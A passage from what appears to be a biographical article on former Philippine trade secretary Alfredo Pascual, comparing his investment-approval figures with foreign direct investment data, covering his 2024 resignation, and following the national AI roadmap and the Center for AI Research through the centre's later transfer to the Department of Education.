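Pascual regarded the investment pipeline as one of his legacies. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Department of Trade & Industry Secretary Alfredo Pascual Resigns* (2024) listed $76.6 billion in the pipeline, $47 billion approved and $1.26 billion implemented during his term. These figures come from two separate counts, so they do not track one set of projects through successive stages.

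In June 2024, there were 231 investment leads worth $76.6 billion. Thirty of them, worth $15.6 billion, were public-private partnerships, according to figures from the Philippine News Agency. The other leads, worth $61 billion, came from Marcos's foreign trips, on which Pascual had accompanied him.

| Stage | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, signed memorandum or letter of intent, or clear financing | The remainder | $42 billion |
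| Applying for registration | 30 | $16 billion |
| Registered | 23 | $1.6 billion |
| Operating | 20 | $1.26 billion |

About 2 percent of the trip leads by value were therefore operating. In an earlier briefing, Pascual had described $19 billion of the leads as "cleared", although $17 billion of that belonged to companies still applying for registration. Some leads moved quickly. He pointed to expansions by Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Yokohama Tire, which already had businesses in the country.

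The $47 billion is almost certainly the ₱2.73 trillion of projects that the BOI and PEZA approved between July 2022 and May 2024, converted at about 58 pesos to the dollar. That total covers 1,090 projects, including those of Filipino investors, and most were unrelated to the president's trips. Investment leads from the trips that were registered and operating came to less than $3 billion. Even if every public-private partnership in the pipeline had also been approved, more than $28 billion of the approvals must have come from elsewhere.

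The $1.26 billion leaves out any approved project that did not begin with a presidential trip, so it does not show that companies had carried out only 3 percent of the $47 billion in approved investment. Pascual expected the approved projects to create 182,000 jobs directly and about a million in all, assuming five further jobs for each direct one, but many of them were still only plans.

Inquirer's *Pascual quits as DTI chief, returning to private sector* (2024) reported that the BOI's approvals for 2023 were 73 percent higher than the year before and the highest in its 56-year history. PEZA's approvals grew from ₱69.3 billion in 2021 to ₱175.7 billion in 2023. Approvals count planned investment, while the central bank's figures for foreign direct investment count money that has arrived from foreigners who own at least 10 percent of a local business. Those figures include share purchases,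 reinvested profits and loans from foreign owners to their Philippine companies, minus withdrawals.

| Year | BOI approvals | Foreign direct investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | $11.98 billion |
| 2022 | ₱729 billion | $9.46 billion |
| 2023 | ₱1.26 trillion | $8.93 billion |
| 2024 | ₱1.62 trillion | $9.40 billion |
| 2025 | ₱817 billion (to November) | $7.79 billion |

The approvals for 2024 come from Inquirer's *DTI*, and those for 2025 from Daily Guardian's *Green Lane certifications hit PHP 1.92T; investments reach PHP 817B*. The foreign direct investment figures come from Inquirer's *FDI inflow to PH shrank 23% in 2022 to $9.2B* (2023) for 2021, GMA News for 2022, the Department of Trade and Industry for 2023 and Chan (2026) for the last two years. The central bank revises its figures, so other reports differ slightly.

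Board of Investments (BOI) approvals more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, but foreign direct investment stayed near $9 billion a year, well below its level in the year before Pascual took office. In 2025, the first full year after he left, foreign direct investment fell to its lowest level since 2015, excluding the pandemic year of 2020.

Foreign projects approved by the BOI and PEZA rose from $1.1 billion in the first half of 2022 to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2023, and Pascual told Marcos that these "will be realized over time", according to the Presidential Communications Office. After approval, a company may still need permits, land, loans and contractors, and it spends most of the money only as it builds. For an offshore wind farm, this takes years. Because wind projects made up so much of the 2023 total, the approved projects would have added little to foreign investment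 by 2025 even if they succeeded.

Delay explains only part of the gap, because the two measures also cover different money. BOI approvals include Filipino investment. If a foreign-owned project borrows from a bank in Manila, the loan does not count as foreign direct investment. Of the $8.9 billion in foreign direct investment received in 2023, $6.5 billion was mainly loans between foreign investors and their Philippine affiliates. New share capital, after withdrawals, was $1.1 billion.

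The two measures had also diverged before Pascual took office. The Department of Finance's *DOF Economic Bulletin on Investment Pledges, FDI, and Capital Formation* (2022) noted that foreign investment approvals in 2021 were half their pre-pandemic level, but foreign direct investment in the first 11 months had already passed its pre-pandemic full-year total. A jump in approvals is therefore a poor predictor of later investment.

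Some of the causes were outside his control. The central bank blamed the global slowdown and high inflation for the 2022 fall, and weak global growth and geopolitical risk for the 2023 fall. But world conditions did not keep investors out of the rest of the region. According to Beltran (2026), in *Why the Philippines is losing out in Southeast Asia's investment boom*, Southeast Asia received $244 billion in 2025, of which the Philippines received just $9 billion, a figure somewhat higher than the central bank's. John Paolo Rivera, an economist at the Philippine Institute for Development Studies, told Chan that infrastructure delays, concerns about the investment climate and competition from neighbouring countries had contributed to that year's fall.

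Foreign direct investment had still not risen as expected in 2026. It fell by 24 percent in the first seven months, to $4.07 billion (Ta-Asan, 2026, *FDI inflows sink 44% in July*). Inflows in August were higher than a year earlier, but the total for the year remained below that of 2025. Pascual's agencies were good at getting investors to register plans, but two years after he left, the central bank's figures showed no sign that the agencies had raised foreign investment.

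### Resignation

The presidential communications office announced on 31 July 2024 that Pascual would leave on 2 August. He said he wanted to return to the private sector, where he could keep using his expertise and spend time with his family. Marcos accepted the resignation, said he was sorry to lose Pascual and called his focus on MSMEs "absolutely correct", according to *Pascual resigns as Trade chief* (Esguerra, 2024).

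Some officials gave the Inquirer a different explanation, alleging anonymously that lacklustre performance was a major reason for his exit. The newspaper noted that nobody had offered an objective basis for this and pointed to the strong approvals at the BOI and PEZA, the measure most favourable to Pascual. A critic could have cited the flat figures for foreign direct investment, but the officials are not reported to have done so, and their claim about why he left remains unproven.

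Rumours had also circulated since 2022 that Frederick Go, a property executive, would replace Pascual. Go had since become the president's special assistant for investment and economic affairs, a role that overlapped with Pascual's work on investment. The overlap may have kept the rumour alive, but it does not show that Go pushed him out. Go repeatedly denied wanting the job and, when the Inquirer asked again on the day of the announcement, answered "Not me". Other rumoured successors included the economic planning secretary, Arsenio Balisacan, and Senator Grace Poe.

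On 2 August Marcos instead appointed Cristina Aldeguer-Roque, the DTI undersecretary responsible for MSMEs, as acting secretary. Pascual joined the board of BDO Unibank before the end of the month.

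## The national AI roadmap and the Center for AI Research

A month before he left the cabinet, Pascual launched a national plan for adopting artificial intelligence, along with a state research centre to support it. His predecessor, Ramon Lopez, had already announced the country's first national AI roadmap on 5 May 2021 and promised a research centre.

### The roadmap Pascual inherited

Lopez wanted the Philippines to become a regional "AI Center of Excellence". In his launch speech, published by the DTI, he said he hoped that processing and analysing data for foreign clients would become the next big source of well-paid jobs after outsourced office work. The roadmap covered infrastructure, research, the workforce and regulation, divided into 42 tasks, according to a BusinessWorld report by Ibañez (2021).

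The private sector was to lead the new research centre. Companies would share its scientists and equipment instead of setting up their own laboratories, and consultancy work would help sustain the centre. Two data scientists at the Asian Institute of Management, Christopher Monterola and Erika Legara, did the research behind the roadmap, and Legara later ran the centre.

Eighteen months after Lopez launched the roadmap, ChatGPT made generative AI, software that produces text and images on request, familiar to the public. The DTI (2024) cited generative AI and newer concerns about ethics and governance as reasons for revising the roadmap. Consultations with universities, companies, government agencies and civil society had been running since 2019, according to the OECD's *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0)* (2026). The Asian Development Bank, Pascual's former employer, supported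 the work.

### The plan of July 2024

Pascual launched the National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 on 3 July 2024. It named four obstacles: Philippine businesses, especially small ones, had few practical uses for AI; computing power and skilled people were scarce; many firms did not know what to do with their data; and the law was unclear on matters such as intellectual property and deepfakes.

The DTI (2024) listed seven priorities in response:

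1. Build reliable digital networks.
2. Improve access to data and get more value from it.
3. Change education to produce future AI specialists.
4. Retrain the existing workforce.
5. Make ethics part of how people develop and use AI.
6. Advance AI research.
7. Speed up innovation by applying AI in industry.

Most of this was beyond a trade secretary's control. *Transforming the Philippine Education Landscape through AI and Data Science* (Ibañez, 2025), a slide deck by the centre's deputy head, spreads the seven priorities across 14 government bodies, including the departments for education, science, labour and finance. Pascual acknowledged the problem at the launch, when he called for a "whole-of-nation approach" and an end to the silos between institutions.

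The roadmap also proposed a committee of experts in AI and data ethics to oversee the use of AI, check compliance and advise regulators. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Philippines Unveils Enhanced National AI Strategy and Research Ambitions* (2024), Rafaelita Aldaba, the DTI undersecretary for competitiveness and innovation, expected to finish the roadmap by the end of 2024, adding detailed targets for investment and GDP and more on ethics and regulation. Pascual left office before the end of that year.

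One target was to raise the country's spending on research and development from 0.30 percent of GDP to 1 percent, a level the DTI said UNESCO recommended. Philippine GDP was about ₱24 trillion in 2023, so reaching the target would have taken roughly ₱170 billion more each year. The new research centre was to receive an average of ₱35 million a year, about 0.02 percent of that increase.

Nobody expected one small AI centre to close the gap, because the target covers all research by companies and the state. But the DTI's launch announcement gave no date for reaching 1 percent and no source of funding, so no department had to meet the target.

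### Pascual's views on AI

Pascual's best-documented concern was jobs. In January 2023 he urged finance executives to retrain their workers so that they would not lose their jobs to automation (Crismundo, *Upskilling necessary to avoid job shedding from automation*, 2023). He accepted that many jobs would disappear, but expected technology to create better ones. He argued that companies should prepare workers for roles that "complement the work of machines" (Outsource Accelerator, *Reskill, upskill employees to avoid job shedding, trade chief says*). In February he added that schools would have to revamp their curriculum (The Manila Times, *DTI emphasizes upskilling workforce, students for digitalization*, 2023).

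He was particularly concerned about outsourcing, in which the Philippines ranked second in the world. "We cannot be complacent," he told the industry that April, according to the Philippine News Agency's *IT-BPM sector urged to continue developing Filipino talents* (2023). OECD figures show that the industry earns $35.5 billion a year, so a fall in demand for its workers would hurt the whole economy.

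Later research supports his choice of industry. In the International Monetary Fund paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, Cucio and Hennig (2025) estimated that about a third of Filipino workers are highly exposed to AI. Around 60 percent of those workers have jobs in which AI is likely to make them more productive. The rest, roughly one in eight Filipino workers, are less likely to benefit in this way. Outsourcing had the largest share of jobs at risk. The paper also recommended retraining, but its estimates cover only exposure and don't show whether enough new jobs would appear, as Pascual expected.

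At the July 2024 launch, he said AI would "definitely" be disruptive and that the country needed the research centre to work out how to respond. He also argued that people would still have to develop ways of using AI in fields such as farming and healthcare. "You need human experts to do that job," he said, according to ABS-CBN's *PH sets up first AI hub for training and research*. He was describing the tools of mid-2024, and his argument weakens as AI takes on more expert work.

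Pascual called the centre a "game-changer" and wanted it to attract investment, especially in manufacturing. Arsenio Balisacan, the economic planning secretary, was more guarded in his speech at the same event. In *Message of Support* (Balisacan, 2024), he cited an estimate that AI could add ₱2.6 trillion a year to the economy if businesses adopted it, but warned that public institutions had too little capacity to oversee AI and that displaced workers would need support.

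Pascual said much less about ethics and regulation. He promised solutions that would be "inclusive and beneficial to all", but the detailed proposals are in the roadmap, and he did not say which uses of AI the government should restrict. No statements by him were found on severe or catastrophic risk from AI, or on any AI topic after he left office.

### A research centre that would pay its way

The Center for AI Research (CAIR) opened on the day the roadmap was launched. Pascual said its budget was ₱70 million over two years, the Philippine News Agency (2024) reported. In May, Aldaba had put it at about ₱75 million, out of ₱350 million for programmes under the Tatak Pinoy industrial policy law. The ₱350.5 million that ABS-CBN reported for CAIR is almost certainly the total for all programmes under the law.

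Aldaba handled much of the preparation. In May she told reporters that her staff were buying equipment and interviewing data scientists, according to the Manila Bulletin. She planned to start with six or seven scientists and to seek partnerships with companies such as Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. CAIR would share a floor of an office building in Makati, Manila's business district, with a pilot factory, DTI staff and start-ups. Pascual expected it to move later to a planned innovation centre on UP's Diliman campus.

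Legara became chief AI and data officer, with Sebastian Ibañez as deputy. The DTI named four other scientists at the launch. The team was already exploring Amazon's AI tools for healthcare and planned to turn to agriculture next. The department was also discussing joint research with AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme.

Pascual's most distinctive contribution was the financial plan he announced. He wanted CAIR to complete two projects for the government and two for companies by the end of 2024. It was to start earning money from research contracts that year and eventually cover most of its costs with that income, reducing its need for public money. Lopez's centre was also meant to earn part of its income from consultancy, but Pascual set a target number of projects and a deadline.

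There was a good case for charging clients. A company that pays for research usually has a real problem to solve, so fees would be some evidence that the scientists' work was useful. Companies too small to employ an AI team could hire one for a single project. The plan also resembled Pascual's approach at UP, where he had wanted to supplement state funding with rent from idle land.

But the obstacles the roadmap identified were also obstacles to CAIR's business. If most firms had few uses for AI and poorly organised data, not many would be ready to commission research, and small firms would find it hardest to pay. Research on some of CAIR's other intended subjects, such as disaster resilience, would benefit the public but give no single company much reason to fund it.

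Project income can also make a research team fragile. Franz de Leon, who directs an institute of the Department of Science and Technology, said in DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program with R&D Prototypes* (2026) that Philippine AI projects had too often depended on temporary funding or specific teams, and that the challenge had been continuity rather than ambition. He was speaking of AI projects in general, but CAIR fits the description. Contracts could reasonably have topped up its subsidy, but expecting them within six months was optimistic. A two-year budget also gave the centre little protection if a new secretary had other plans.

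### From industry to schools

Pascual's successor, Cristina Roque, had other plans. On 20 February 2025, less than eight months after CAIR opened, the Department of Education (DepEd) relaunched it as the Education Center for AI Research. The education secretary, Sonny Angara, said the centre seemed to be "no longer a priority" where it was (Chi, 2025, *'This is the future'*). He blamed "the current administration", but it was the trade secretary, not the president, who had changed since CAIR's launch.

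In April Roque gave DepEd ten powerful computers bought with Tatak Pinoy money, and the two departments planned to complete the transfer by June, according to Daily Guardian's *DTI, DepEd Launch AI Program to Modernize Education* (2025). She explained that "research does not belong to the DTI", according to Malaya's *DepEd to host PH Center for AI Research* (2025). She was disagreeing with the design itself, since Pascual had put research at the centre of the DTI's AI plans.

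The scientists had begun some of the education work before the move. Chi reported that they were already designing software to detect stunting, wasting and disabilities in children from images. This work may count towards the two government projects Pascual wanted. No report of a paid contract with a company was found.

The centre promised seven tools for June 2025. Besides screening children, they were meant to answer questions from the public, map natural hazards around schools, match schools with donors, improve the distribution of subsidies and analyse the results of an examination for school heads. Later that year the tool for detecting malnutrition was approved for a trial in ten Manila schools. The centre, now called ECAIR, lists more than 13 active projects on its website but gives no results from the trial.

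The centre's purpose has changed more than its people. Legara was still managing director in February 2026, when DepEd (2026) announced a partnership with a British-funded education programme that had chosen the Philippines as one of six countries to support. In 2025 the centre's mission statement still mentioned industrial competitiveness, but all seven of its main projects were for schools.

The centre survived because another government department, DepEd, now funds and houses it. The plan for a self-financing centre serving industry lapsed. Pascual's optimistic timetable contributed to the risk, but he had only a month to carry it out, and Roque decided to give the centre away before the two-year budget was due to run out.

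In August 2026 the DTI returned to helping businesses with AI in a more modest form, opening the AI and Scale-Up Center with Converge, an internet provider, in the Makati building once intended for CAIR. The centre offers training, demonstrations and technical advice, according to Quiambao (2026) in *DTI, Converge open AI center for Filipino businesses*. It is meant to help firms use existing technology, which requires far fewer scientists than developing new systems.

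### Who leads AI policy now

Leadership of national AI policy also moved away from the DTI. The Presidential Communications Office said that in March 2025 Marcos asked the Department of Science and Technology to lead a study of AI. On 20 May he approved the department's National AI Strategy for the Philippines, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. approves national AI strategy*.

In February 2026 the science department launched a national AI research centre, which it intends to outlast individual projects and funding cycles. This revived the idea of a national centre, but without relying on the contract income that Pascual had planned for CAIR. Market Monitor's *Government putting in over P2.6-B for AI projects* put funding for the department's AI projects at about 37 times CAIR's two-year budget, though the two figures may cover different periods.

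A third department, the Department of Information and Communications Technology, took on infrastructure. In September 2026 it published an eight-year plan that calls for $34.4 billion in public and private investment, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT rolls out 8-year AI infra roadmap, eyes $34.4-billion investments* (2026).

On 12 November 2026 Marcos signed an executive order creating a National Artificial Intelligence Council, which reports directly to him. According to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026), the order also adopted a governance framework covering ethics, standards, risk-based policy and resources. Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026) reported that the council will coordinate and supervise the government's AI work, and that the president's spokesperson, Claire Castro, said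 the aim was "unified direction".

Roadmap 2.0 had called for a governance framework and cooperation between departments. Both ideas survived Pascual's departure, though the planning department prepared the framework. The OECD still listed the roadmap as a DTI initiative in April 2026. But the DTI holds neither of the top posts on the new council, which the president's executive secretary chairs, with the planning secretary as vice-chair.
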